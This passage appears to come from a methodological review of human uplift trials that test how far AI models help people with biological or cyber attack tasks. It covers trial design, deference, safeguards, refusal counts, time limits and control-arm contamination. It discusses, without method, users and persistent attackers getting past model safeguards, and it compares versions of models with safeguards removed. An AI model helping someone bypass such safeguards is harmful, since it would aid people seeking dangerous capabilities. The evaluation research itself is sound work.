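In June 2026, Anthropic switched from testing individuals to testing teams for its trial of Mythos 5. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams, and Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

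Six teams are too few to establish this. If all six were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. No teams worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours, but their estimate is a weaker comparison than a control arm.

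When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. In separate tests, biology experts who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or worse than Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged overall that the newer model was modestly more capable.

By November the tasks had changed again. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to the system card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The estimate for Mythos 5 was almost five times the Mythos 5.2 estimate, but the crop-disease task was different, so the figures do not show that Mythos 5.2 saves less time. Most participants believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Teams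 also had trouble with Anthropic's software and tools, which could have lowered their scores regardless of the model's ability.

### When models change during a trial

Trials can last longer than a model remains the best available. In both large biology trials of February 2026, the models available to participants changed during the trial. Random assignment still makes the comparison between people with and without AI fair, provided both groups work over the same period. But the result measures the effect of access to a changing set of models, which may differ from the effect of any one of them.

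Suppose people answer 5% of questions correctly without AI, 15% with an old model and 35% with its replacement. If participants in the AI arm do half their work with each model, they will average 25%. The trial's ratio of AI to non-AI scores will be 5, although the ratio is 3 for the old model and 7 for the new one.

The timing can also distort comparisons between tasks. In Active Site's trial, virus production came after cell culture, so participants were more likely to have newer models for virus production. If AI helped more with that task, the reason could be the task or the model. Zhang and colleagues' trial would have a similar problem if participants answered some question sets mostly at the start of the two months and others mostly at the end.

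When a model is replaced during a trial, comparing the AI arm's results before and after the change does not isolate the new model's effect, because participants also improve with practice. The control arm shows how much they improve at the task, but not how much they improve at using AI. Researchers could separate these effects by switching participants to the new model at randomly assigned times. They could instead keep one version throughout, but its developer might withdraw it, and the results would be more out of date when published.

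Even when nothing changes during a trial, participants may have a choice of models. Aguirre and colleagues report that the AI tools in RAND's cyber trial ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, to GPT-5, released that August, so no single release date describes that treatment arm. At the least, researchers should record which version produced each answer so that others can analyse the versions separately.

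A related problem is that developers often have to start trials before a model is finished. Anthropic's participants usually work with an earlier version that lacks safeguards, and the company uses automated tests to check that this version's abilities are similar to those of the released model. Anthropic is unclear about which version it tested in the system card for Mythos 5.1, where it first states that all the evaluations used the final version and then that participants generally used an earlier one. Amazon's trial also tested a model before release, and Gupta and colleagues caution that their findings do not describe the model customers received.

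### When the model is better than its user

If a model can do a task better than the person using it, the trial's result depends heavily on how often that person accepts the model's answer. A simple formula shows why. Let h be the person's accuracy without AI, m the model's accuracy alone and d the share of questions on which the person submits the model's answer. If the person does not know which of the model's answers are right, then:

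Accuracy with AI = d × m + (1 − d) × h

The gain is therefore d × (m − h). With h at 10% and m at 50%, someone who always defers to the model gains 40 percentage points, and someone who defers a quarter of the time gains 10. The gains in two trials of the same model could differ by a factor of four just because one group trusted the model more or was told to use it.

The formula fits some of Zhang and colleagues' results better than others. On questions about handling human pathogens, novices with AI did about as well as the models alone, as the formula predicts if they always deferred. On molecular biology methods, they scored only about half as high as the models, which implies that they deferred on at most about half of the questions.

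The same issue affects people with much more training. In the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, using agent software with extra tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the PhD-level biologists who used the model, and all five scored at least as high as the median participant. Five runs are too few to show that the model did better alone, but the results give no sign that the biologists improved its work.

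A newer model raises m, so people who defer to it as often as they did to an older one should gain more. They may also defer more often as they learn to trust it, which would increase uplift further where the model is right. The formula leaves out users' ability to choose when to defer, and a user who recognises wrong answers can do better than both the model and their own unaided work.

Expertise seems to help with that choice. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The model gave optimistic plans at first but revised them readily when challenged. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview felt it helped most in the areas they knew least, but one warned that people also find it harder to notice mistakes outside their own field.

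Researchers can measure deference directly by comparing the model's answer with the answers each participant gives before and after seeing it. They could also tell a randomly chosen group to submit the model's answer every time. If that group scored highest, people's reluctance to rely on the model would be limiting uplift, and an attacker could easily overcome that reluctance.

### Release date or measured ability

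Benchmark scores sometimes predict uplift better than release dates do. On a set of virology questions from SecureBio, Opus 4.5 scored 0.477 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.483. These nearly equal scores are consistent with the trial of new biological workflows, where the two models did not differ significantly. Based on release dates, Opus 4.6 would have been expected to help people more.

Later in the series, too, newer models did not always score higher. Mythos Preview scored 0.57 on the same questions in April 2026, while Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 in May. Developers release models of different sizes and prices, so a cheaper model can come out after a stronger one.

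But benchmarks can also rank models wrongly. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of its automated biology tests. It then gave both models 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins for a specified purpose. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One of Opus 5's two runs produced 17 designs and dropped part of the goal, and the other produced none. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work, a weakness that short tests had not revealed. Anthropic judged it less capable overall than Mythos 5 and ran no uplift trials on it. Three runs are limited evidence, but they tested the kind of long task that matters most for an attack.

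Small changes in testing can reverse a ranking as well. In the original version of the virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Human participants and models may also have unequal resources. MCNAIR estimates that the humans in a test of RNA design had two to ten times the resources of Mythos 5.1. A larger computing budget might have raised the model's score.

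Many benchmarks have also become too easy to separate the leading models. Epoch AI found that models quickly approached the highest possible scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Once every new model scores 95% or more on a test, its scores cannot be used to predict which model will help people most.

The model's own score on the trial's task, with the same tools and time limit as participants, would be a better predictor of uplift. Subtracting the control arm's score from it would give the most that people could gain simply by deferring to the model. Researchers can easily measure the model's score on questions, written plans and cyber challenges, but not on bench work.

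## Safeguards and how well participants use the model

Two trials of the same model can give different results if one team removes the safeguards and the other leaves them on. The first trial estimates how much the model can help people without safeguards, while the second estimates how much the released product can help them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and only Fable 5.1 is generally available. Trials of the two could find very different uplift and both be accurate.

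Developers need the first estimate to decide how strong their safeguards should be. Anthropic gives trusted testers a version without safeguards so it can assess the model's maximum capabilities. That estimate also covers the risk that someone steals the model or bypasses its safeguards after release. The second estimate is more useful to an official who wants to know what the product adds to today's risk. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that tests run only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if those safeguards failed. Under their reporting standard, developers should state which safeguards were active.

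The average gain from a released product can also hide a serious risk. Suppose a model without safeguards raises success by 20 percentage points, and its safeguards completely block nine in ten users. The average gain is then only 2 points, too small for most trials to detect, but users who get past the safeguards still gain 20. If attackers are more persistent than paid participants, more than one in ten of them may get through.

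Most trials estimated only one of the two quantities. The trial in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* estimated both, because one group used the model with safeguards and another used it without them.

| Trial | Safeguards | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | On, judging by the advice participants received | Access to 2023 models for users who had some guidance |
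| Anthropic, Claude 3 | On for one group, off for another | Both quantities |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Standard GPT-4 for students, a version that answered directly for experts | Public access for students, the model's ability for experts |
| Anthropic, as listed by the Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Removed | The model's ability |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Safety classifiers off | Something close to the models' ability |
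| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | On | Public access |
| Aguirre and colleagues, 2026 | On, since many participants met refusals | Public access |

Active Site's trial is hard to classify by its safeguards. Safety classifiers are separate programs that check requests and answers, so even with them off, a model can still refuse because of its training. Refusals were probably rare anyway, because participants were doing routine work with harmless materials.

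Whether safeguards were on does not explain the spread of results. With safeguards on, results range from no significant gain in RAND's biology trial to an odds ratio of 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' trial. With them off or partly off, results range from no gain on Active Site's main endpoint to a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. Safeguards may still have reduced uplift in some trials, but the trials also differed in tasks and models, so comparing them would not reveal this effect.

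### RAND's biology trial of 2024

Mouton and colleagues tested two models from the summer of 2023, so their result is now of historical interest. Twelve main teams of three people played groups planning a biological attack. The four scenarios had attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of the models.

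Four experts in biology and four in security graded each plan. The researchers combined the grades for biological and operational feasibility using a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan graded 8 for biology and 2 for operations would therefore score 4, rather than the ordinary average of 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

The teams without AI did 0.22 points better, and Gupta and colleagues give a p-value of 0.64 for that gap. Together, these figures imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. The trial was therefore good evidence against a large benefit from those models, but it could not rule out a modest one.

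Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' ability as assistants. But the null result could also mean that safeguards kept the models from helping or that the teams used them badly. The conversations provide some support for the researchers' explanation, because the problematic answers the models gave generally repeated information that was easy to find online. Removing the safeguards might therefore have made little difference, unless they were blocking better answers than the ones the models gave.

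The teams' skills were another source of uncertainty. Mouton and colleagues think differences in background and approach probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. They added three teams to explore this, including one whose members knew language models very well but lacked experience in biology or operations. A single team cannot show whether skill with AI matters, because its score also depends on everything else about its three members. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the results of RAND's study and another recent experiment were inconclusive and should mainly guide future research.

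### Testing both versions in one trial

In the Claude 3 trial, people answered harmful biological questions with Google alone, with the safeguarded model or with the model without safeguards. Anthropic reports that the group using the model without safeguards was slightly more accurate than the Google group and took less time, while the group using the safeguarded model showed no change on either measure. Anthropic had decided that an accuracy gain above 25% among people below expert level would be an early warning sign, and the trial did not reach that threshold.

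A trial with three randomly assigned arms can separate the effects of the model and its safeguards. Let C be the control arm's average score, S the score with the safeguarded model and U the score with the unsafeguarded one:

Uplift from the model's ability = U − C

Uplift from the released product = S − C

Effect of the safeguards = U − S

Suppose the averages are 20% for the control arm, 25% for the arm using the model with safeguards and 45% for the arm using it without safeguards. Without safeguards, the model raises the average by 25 percentage points, and the safeguards reduce that gain by 20 points. All three arms have the same task, the same kind of participants and the same baseline, so none of these can explain the difference between the two arms that use the model.

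Comparing separate trials can't ensure that a difference in gains comes from the safeguards. For example, the unsafeguarded model might raise scores from 20% to 45% in one trial, while the safeguarded model raises them from 40% to 60% in another trial with an easier task. The gains are 25 and 20 percentage points, so the safeguards seem to reduce the gain by only 5 points. But the safeguarded model might have raised scores far less on the first trial's task.

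Comparing separate trials is also less precise, because chance variation in the two control arms adds to that in the two treatment arms. If every arm has the same number of people and scores vary equally, this doubles the variance of the estimated effect of safeguards. A three-arm trial with 300 people would estimate that effect as precisely as two separate trials with 800 people in total.

The two versions must also be identical except for their safeguards. Training a model to refuse less could change its abilities, and a developer might remove safeguards from an early version that is weaker than the released one. OpenAI's 2024 trial could not isolate the effect of safeguards because experts and students used different versions.

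The Claude 3 result is weak evidence about safeguards despite its useful design. Anthropic's account of the biological tests does not give the number of participants, the size of the gains or their margins of error. The difference between a minor gain in one group and no change in another could easily be due to chance. The model also helped only slightly without safeguards in 2024, so the result cannot show how well safeguards would limit the help people get from a much more useful model.

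### Why refusal figures are hard to compare

The trials that report on refusals counted different things.

| Trial | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues, cyber | Participants with AI who met at least one refusal | Half, of whom 40% needed three or more follow-ups |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology | Participants with AI whose notes described a struggle with safeguards | 10.4%, leaving 89.6% who described none |
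| OpenAI, biology | Conversations with refusals or technical errors, found by text search | About 10% for students and 1% for experts |
| Hong and colleagues, biology | No comparable count, with safety classifiers off | Not applicable |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. In RAND's cyber trial, about one in five people with AI (40% of half) needed three or more follow-ups, which is closer to the 10.4% in Zhang and colleagues' trial who described a struggle. RAND's figure of one half would include people who met a single refusal and quickly moved on, but Zhang and colleagues' figure might not.

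Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals made participants less efficient. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would not be enough to measure how much refusals reduced uplift. People who get further through an attack chain have more reason to ask for sensitive help, so those who met refusals might even have had higher success rates.

Zhang and colleagues describe the 89.6% as people who reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards, but the figure includes anyone who did not mention a struggle with safeguards. The researchers never asked about refusals directly. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph of reflections, with suggested topics such as where they had got stuck and when a model had been misleading or frustrating. A language model then labelled these notes.

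The figure also appears to include some people more than once, possibly once for each set of tasks. The published percentages for people with AI all fit a total of 77 (8 out of 77 is 10.4%), but the trial had only 57 participants. Another label, "LLM refusal", applied to 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those without it. Since the second group had no model to refuse them, the label must have covered something else, at least in part.

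Participants may also not complain about safeguards that affected them. A novice may not recognise an incomplete answer as a partial refusal, or may give up on a question and write about something else. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers could deter misuse better than open refusals, because users may not notice them. If so, the most effective safeguards might produce the fewest complaints, and their effect would look like a lack of ability in the model.

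When Zhang and colleagues tested four models without human users on the long virology design task, two refused most or all of the requests. Refusals could therefore have contributed to the lack of uplift on that task, as could the research paper that both groups received.

The large gain on the other benchmarks is better evidence about safeguards than the notes are. It shows that the models still gave novices a lot of help, though not how much more they would have given without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues logged almost all the participants' requests to the models. Counting the refusals in those conversations would have been more reliable than relying on participants to mention them.

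### Training, underuse and overuse

Even without safeguards, a trial underestimates a model's full ability if participants use the model badly. Researchers have tried to reduce this problem by training participants, but the amount of training has varied. RAND's biology teams received a two-page introduction to AI assistants, and the researchers suggested that each main team include someone with experience of language models. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had already evaluated models or practised writing prompts.

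The four-hour course in Hong and colleagues' trial included exercises on using images, working with documents and dealing with false answers. The examples were generic, so the course did not teach the laboratory tasks. All participants took it before random assignment, so any general benefit from it could not be mistaken for an effect of AI access. The course was short compared with the 156 hours of scheduled laboratory sessions, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials could offer stronger and more frequent training.

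Training could correct two opposite mistakes. Underuse means failing to ask the model for help or rejecting its correct answers, and overuse means accepting its wrong ones. Which mistake lowers performance more depends on how well people can do without the model. The table below uses invented figures for a model that answers half of all questions correctly. Users who reject its answer give their own.

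| User | Accuracy without AI | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who accepts everything | 10% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Novice who rejects half at random | 10% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Novice who checks well | 10% | 90% | 30% | 49% |
| Expert who accepts everything | 40% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Expert who checks well | 40% | 90% | 30% | 61% |

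Careful checking helps novices little here, because they can rarely correct the errors they find. Experts often can, so they do worse by accepting every answer. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that novices who deferred more tended to score better. In their sample, 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify the models' output, and about half described uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

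The same checking would be more useful in a laboratory. A novice who rejects a wrong list of materials may not know the right one, but can avoid wasting several days on an experiment that cannot work. Training people to trust the model more could therefore raise their scores on questions but lower their success in the laboratory.

Users' skill can also affect how strong safeguards appear to be. Novices who never get far enough to ask a sensitive question won't be refused, so safeguards could appear to make no difference in a trial that barely tested them. More skilled users might ask those questions and be refused.

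### Does heavier use lead to success?

Participants in Active Site's trial each used between almost no tokens and 1.4 million (tokens are the pieces of words that models process). Hong and colleagues report that 40% of participants never uploaded an image. That figure may be too high, because the count left out Claude, whose data did not include uploaded files. Claude accounted for about a quarter of the tokens.

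Participants whose average use per session was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Starting from the AI arm's success rate of 68.8%, that would mean a rise to about 75%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall to 61% to a rise to 86%. Hong and colleagues say the result argues against a simple relationship in which more use brings more success. But the interval includes 1.79, the odds ratio for having access to AI at all, so the result doesn't rule out an association that large.

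Even a precise estimate would not have shown the effect of heavier use, because access to AI was assigned at random but participants chose how much to use it. The invented example below shows how misleading a comparison of heavy and light users can be if struggling people ask for more help. In it, heavy use raises everyone's chance of success by 15 percentage points, but most heavy users were struggling.

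| Group | Light users | Their success rate | Heavy users | Their success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able novices | 80 | 80% | 20 | 95% |
| Struggling novices | 20 | 40% | 80 | 55% |
| Everyone | 100 | 72% | 100 | 63% |

Heavy users do worse overall, even though heavy use helps people in both groups. Bias can also make use look more helpful than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory studies, use and success may have been linked because persistent participants both used the model more and succeeded more often.

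Active Site's measure of use covered all the tasks, while its measure of success covered only cell culture. Someone who mastered cell culture early and then spent weeks asking about DNA assembly would count as a heavy user, even if AI had contributed little to their success in cell culture. The number of tokens also doesn't measure the quality of the questions. A long, confused conversation could use more tokens than a short one that solved the problem.

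Researchers could test the effect of heavier use by randomly choosing some people in the AI arm to receive regular reminders or extra training. Suppose reminders led people to send ten more prompts a day and raised their success rate by 4 percentage points. The estimated gain would be 0.4 points for each additional daily prompt, provided the reminders affect success only by increasing use. Extra training would probably not meet that condition, since it should also improve the questions people ask, but the trial would still show whether training increases uplift.

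## Time limits and what the control group can look up

Uplift is the gap in performance between people with AI and people without it. Both groups learn as they work, so the gap researchers measure depends on the time limit. It also depends on what the control group may look up. Two teams could therefore test the same model on the same task with similar people and still get different results.

### The gap between two learning curves

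The simplest learning curve assumes that people who have not yet succeeded do so at a constant rate:

Success by time t = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

In the invented example below, the success rate is 0.1 per hour without AI and 0.2 per hour with it, so AI always doubles the rate.

| Time allowed | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
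| Half an hour | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 1.95 | 2.1 |
| 7 hours | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 hours | 63% | 86% | 23 points | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 30 hours | 95% | Nearly 100% | 5 points | 1.05 | 21 |

Doubling the rate at which people succeed squares the share who have not yet succeeded. After half an hour, that share is 95% in the control arm and 0.95², or about 90%, in the AI arm. If p is the share of the control arm that has succeeded, the risk ratio is 2 − p and the risk difference is p × (1 − p). As p rises, the ratio falls steadily, while the difference rises until p reaches 50% and then falls.

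A team that stopped this trial after half an hour would report that AI nearly doubles success, and a team that stopped it after 30 hours would report almost no effect. Odds ratios avoid the ceiling that limits risk ratios, but here the odds ratio climbs from about 2 to 21 even though the help from AI never changes. Only the ratio of the two rates, called the hazard ratio, stays the same. To estimate it well, researchers need to record when each person succeeds.

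Deadlines have a stronger effect on tasks whose stages must be completed in order. Suppose a task has three such stages, and AI doubles the rate at which people finish each one. When 6.6% of the control arm has finished all three, 28% of the AI arm will have, a ratio of 4.2. People with AI save time at every stage, and under a tight deadline the total time saved determines who finishes.

AI could also change how many people ever succeed. If, given unlimited time, 10% of people could solve a problem without AI and 40% could solve it with AI, and those people worked equally fast in both groups, the AI group's success rate would be four times the control group's at every time limit. The difference between the two rates would grow towards 30 percentage points as the limit increased. Extra time therefore shrinks uplift when AI only makes people faster, but not when it lets them do something they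 could never do without it.

### Limits from minutes to weeks

The time limits in these trials vary widely. Zhang and colleagues gave novices 90 minutes for each question in four of their sets and up to 13 hours for the longest design task. Participants had eight hours in RAND's cyber trial and eight weeks in Active Site's trial. The control arm's success rate is a better guide than the time limit to where on the learning curve a trial stopped, because harder tasks take longer.

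| Task | Time allowed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (average score) | 1.5 hours a question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Long virology design task (average score) | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| RNA measurement (people who succeeded) | About 23 days | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| Cell culture (people who succeeded) | About 53 days | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Pipetting (people who succeeded) | About 53 days | 77.6% | 81.8% |

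The last three tasks come from Active Site's trial, in which Hong and colleagues released some tasks later than others. For logistical reasons, participants could not start RNA measurement until the 23rd of the 39 sessions. If people had kept succeeding at the same rate for 53 days, about 14% of the control arm and 22% of the AI arm would have finished. The difference between the arms would have doubled from about 4 to 8 percentage points, with almost no change in the ratio. Some of the variation between tasks in this trial may therefore come from differences in how much time participants had for each one.

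Cell culture gives the clearest evidence on speed. Half the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, and half the control arm by day 45. Hong and colleagues also compared average times within a 53-day window, counting anyone who never succeeded as taking all 53 days. The average was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without, a difference of 6.0 days (95% interval 1.0 to 11.1). This is smaller than the 14-day gap between the medians because many people in both arms never succeeded, and all of them were counted as 53 days.

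If the rate of success was constant, AI raised it by a factor of about 1.45. The medians (45 divided by 31) and the final success rates both give this figure. The rate can't have been exactly constant, since participants had to keep cells alive through three rounds of growth and nobody could do that in the first few days. But the estimate suggests that the published risk ratio of 1.25 for cell culture would have been higher, perhaps close to 1.45, if the trial had stopped when few people had succeeded.

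The pipetting results show that AI can help people succeed sooner without greatly raising the share who eventually succeed. The median time to success was 2.0 days with AI and 3.1 without it. Hong and colleagues compared completion times with two tests, and only one found a significant difference. By the end, the two arms' success rates were 4 percentage points apart. These results don't fit a constant rate of success, under which a group that reached 50% in three days would have reached nearly 100% within a month. About a fifth of participants never succeeded, including some who had left the trial.

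Among people who succeeded, those with AI also needed fewer attempts, with a median of 3 compared with 4 for cell culture, and 5 compared with 8 for pipetting. A trial that allowed only one attempt would miss this kind of benefit or record it as a difference in success rates. For the other three tasks and the core sequence, the average time in the AI arm ranged from 1.4 days shorter to 0.4 days longer than in the control arm. None of these differences was significant, and most people in both arms never finished those tasks.

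Zhang and colleagues also asked participants every 30 minutes for their best answer and their confidence in it. On most benchmarks, scores improved over time with AI and stayed largely flat without it. The improvement appeared in the questions on human pathogens, a set of short-answer research problems and the DNA-design task. This suggests that AI let novices solve problems they could not solve alone, and that a longer time limit would have widened the gap between the two groups.

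Low motivation could also explain the control arm's flat scores. Participants could stop once they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, and most of those doing the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. An attacker who wanted to succeed might keep searching for days. Active Site also paid by the hour but added a bonus for completing the study.

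Differences in time limits are therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the two large biology trials. An eight-week limit could have hidden an increase in speed if most of the control arm had finished, but only 6.6% completed the core sequence. At that level, doubling people's speed should have multiplied the completion rate by about 1.9 for a single task, or 4.2 for the three-stage chain in the example above. The observed ratio was 0.79. The core sequence didn't exactly match that chain, since people could work on DNA assembly and cell culture in parallel, but the result is hard to reconcile with AI doubling people's speed at every task.

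Long trials can also be too slow to keep up with model releases. METR notes that developers typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR proposes a separate series of in-depth trials, perhaps two a year, to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers can run on every model. This would work only if a developer could strengthen a model's safeguards after release. A developer can't recall a model that anyone can download, even if a trial later reveals a serious risk.

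### Keeping AI out of the control arm

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in AI trials than in drug trials, because a drug trial's control group usually cannot get the drug, while almost anyone can open a chatbot. The risk is greater in longer trials, which give participants more opportunities to break the rules or pick up AI-assisted methods from others.

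Participants in Active Site's trial did their research only during sessions, on laptops and smartphones that the team supplied. Filters on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The two arms worked in separate spaces, and the rules prohibited everyone from studying the tasks at home.

The control group could use search engines, videos, scientific databases and online textbooks. It could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the team blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. Outside the trial, a novice could describe a failed experiment on a forum and get advice from an expert. If AI mainly replaces that kind of help, banning the help from the trial makes AI look more useful than it would be in practice. The ban may be fairly realistic for someone planning an attack, though, because asking strangers for advice could attract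 attention.

Zhang and colleagues relied more on instructions, telling the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The platform recorded use of its own models, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out use of others. They argue that most people doing the written tasks were in-person staff with little reason to cheat. This argument does not clearly apply to the 47 people who did the coding tasks, for which many programmers would normally use AI.

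Secret use of AI by the control group would probably have reduced the measured uplift, so it is a poor explanation for the large gain in this trial. The alternating design for the question sets could also have reduced the gain, because people could apply what they had learned from a model to a later task without one. Paskov and colleagues call such indirect effects "spillovers" and control participants' own use of AI "contamination".

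In their summary, Aguirre and colleagues state that the control groups in RAND's cyber trial had no AI access, but do not list what other resources the groups could use or explain how the ban was enforced. The meaning of the result depends on those details. With ordinary web access, people in the control groups could have looked up error messages and read guides to similar challenges. If they had no internet access, the trial would have measured the combined value of AI and everything else online. If their search engine showed AI summaries, they would have had some AI help.

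### How contamination shrinks the measured effect

A simple formula shows how much contamination matters. Let c be the average success rate without AI and e the number of percentage points that using AI adds. Random assignment should make c the same in both arms, apart from chance. If a share u₁ of the treatment arm and a share u₀ of the control arm use AI, the average success rates are:

Treatment arm = c + u₁ × e

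Control arm = c + u₀ × e

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

Observed difference = e × (u₁ − u₀)

Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 30%, a true difference of 20 percentage points. If 90% of the treatment arm and 10% of the control arm use AI, their success rates will be 28% and 12%. The observed difference will be 16 points, or 80% of the true one, and the risk ratio will fall from 3 to 2.3. People in the treatment arm who don't use AI reduce the difference just as much as people in the control arm who secretly do.

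In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted using AI during the study, two of them once and two occasionally. Given the filters, they probably did so outside the sessions, but they were not asked where. In the AI arm, 75 of 77 people used the models, and the other two left within 48 hours. The difference in use was about 92 percentage points. Dividing the observed gain of 13.5 points in cell culture by 0.92 gives an estimated gain of 14.7 points from using the models.

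Even this small correction is probably too large, because it treats someone who used AI once as equal to someone who used it for eight weeks. But seven people in the control arm did not answer the survey, and others may have lied. If all seven had used AI as much as the AI arm did, the corrected gain would be 16.3 points. Contamination could hide a true gain of 30 points only if about half the control arm had used AI that much. It is therefore very unlikely to explain why Active Site found so little uplift.

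The formula assumes that AI helps every user equally. If the people who cheated in the example above gained 40 points instead of 20, the control arm's success rate would be 14% and the observed difference would be only 14 points. This could happen if people who know how to get good answers from AI are more tempted to use it. The formula also leaves out spillovers, which can help people who never use AI.

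Hong and colleagues found that excluding the four people who admitted using AI did not change their conclusions. In a trial with more contamination, excluding them could bias the result, because people who cheat may differ in ability or motivation from those who don't. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the formula to estimate how much the result could change.

That requires participants to be honest about whether they used AI. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without a penalty. This would be especially useful if participants would otherwise lose their pay for admitting it. The interviewees also recommend monitoring, separate schedules for the two arms and incentives to follow the rules.

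### When both arms have the key paper

The resources a control group is given can affect a trial's result as much as the resources it is denied. Zhang and colleagues' novices scored higher with AI on every benchmark except Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour design task. On that task, people with AI averaged 0.534 and people without it averaged 0.582, which the researchers considered statistically similar.

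Both groups received the published paper describing the method underlying the task. They had two hours to study it and up to 11 more to complete the task's six linked parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper removed much of the benefit of AI, because participants no longer had to find the right source, only interpret it.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the trial did not test it. Nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the researchers could not measure how much larger the gain from AI would have been without it. The task also differed from the others in length and subject, and only about 15 people took part. Any of these factors, or refusals by the models, could have contributed to the result.

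The two groups did equally well on the first part, the AI group did significantly better on the fourth, and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth. If AI could only help people find the paper, the AI group should not have done clearly better on any part, although one significant result among six could be due to chance.

The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the human participants, so they graded the last part on seven criteria instead of ten. The omission makes comparisons between people and models working alone less reliable, but it should have affected both human groups about equally.

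A trial could test the explanation by randomly assigning people to four groups that get the paper, AI, both or neither. Suppose scores were 20% with neither, 50% with AI alone, 58% with the paper alone and 60% with both. AI would add 30 percentage points for people without the paper but only 2 for people with it. That would suggest AI helps people who don't know where to look much more than it helps a group that already has an expert or a good collection of papers.

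In Active Site's trial, neither arm received a key paper, so AI could have given people a clear lead by finding suitable methods. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and a misleading search tool can be worse than a slower one that finds the right method.

### The internet without AI

Researchers usually describe the control condition as "internet only", but the ordinary internet now includes AI. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) estimates that Google accounted for 92% of AI search traffic in August 2025, while ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and four other services shared the remaining 8%. A team that blocked every chatbot but not Google's AI summaries would therefore have missed the main way people encountered AI while searching.

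*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, a field experiment with about 1,500 people, reverses the usual roles by giving its control group Google's standard AI summaries. One treatment group uses a browser extension that hides the summaries, and another gets a version of search with more AI. Researchers who study how people normally search already have to artificially create an internet without AI.

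Anthropic argues that researchers should compare AI with the most accessible alternative. By that standard, a control group without AI becomes less realistic each year. Participants in that group have to give up tools they use every day and may search less effectively without them. Filters also cannot remove the AI-written text now on many ordinary websites or what people have already learned from chatbots.

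Letting the control group use whatever AI is already available would make the comparison more realistic but would hide long-term change. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, and each year's new model raises success by 5 percentage points. After four years, 30% would succeed with the latest model. A trial comparing the latest model with the previous year's would show a gain of 5 points, while one comparing it with no AI would show a gain of 20. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues calls this a "boiling frog" problem, because small gains can conceal a large overall increase in what people can do.

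The right control group depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A developer that wants to know how much risk a new model would add should compare it with the tools people already have, including other companies' models. An official who wants to know how much AI has changed the threat overall needs a control group without AI. A trial could answer both questions with three groups: one using no AI, one using existing models and one using the new model.

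Whichever comparison researchers choose, they should list the tools available to the control group. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues propose standard sets of tools for common settings, which would make trials easier to compare. Each set would need a date, because the help a novice gets from a search engine can differ greatly between 2023 and 2026.

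## Developer, government and academic trials

The organisation behind a trial influences its design, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs a different trial from a government studying attackers. The organisation's interests might also affect the result even when the design is the same, for example through how staff help participants, how they analyse the data or whether they publish.

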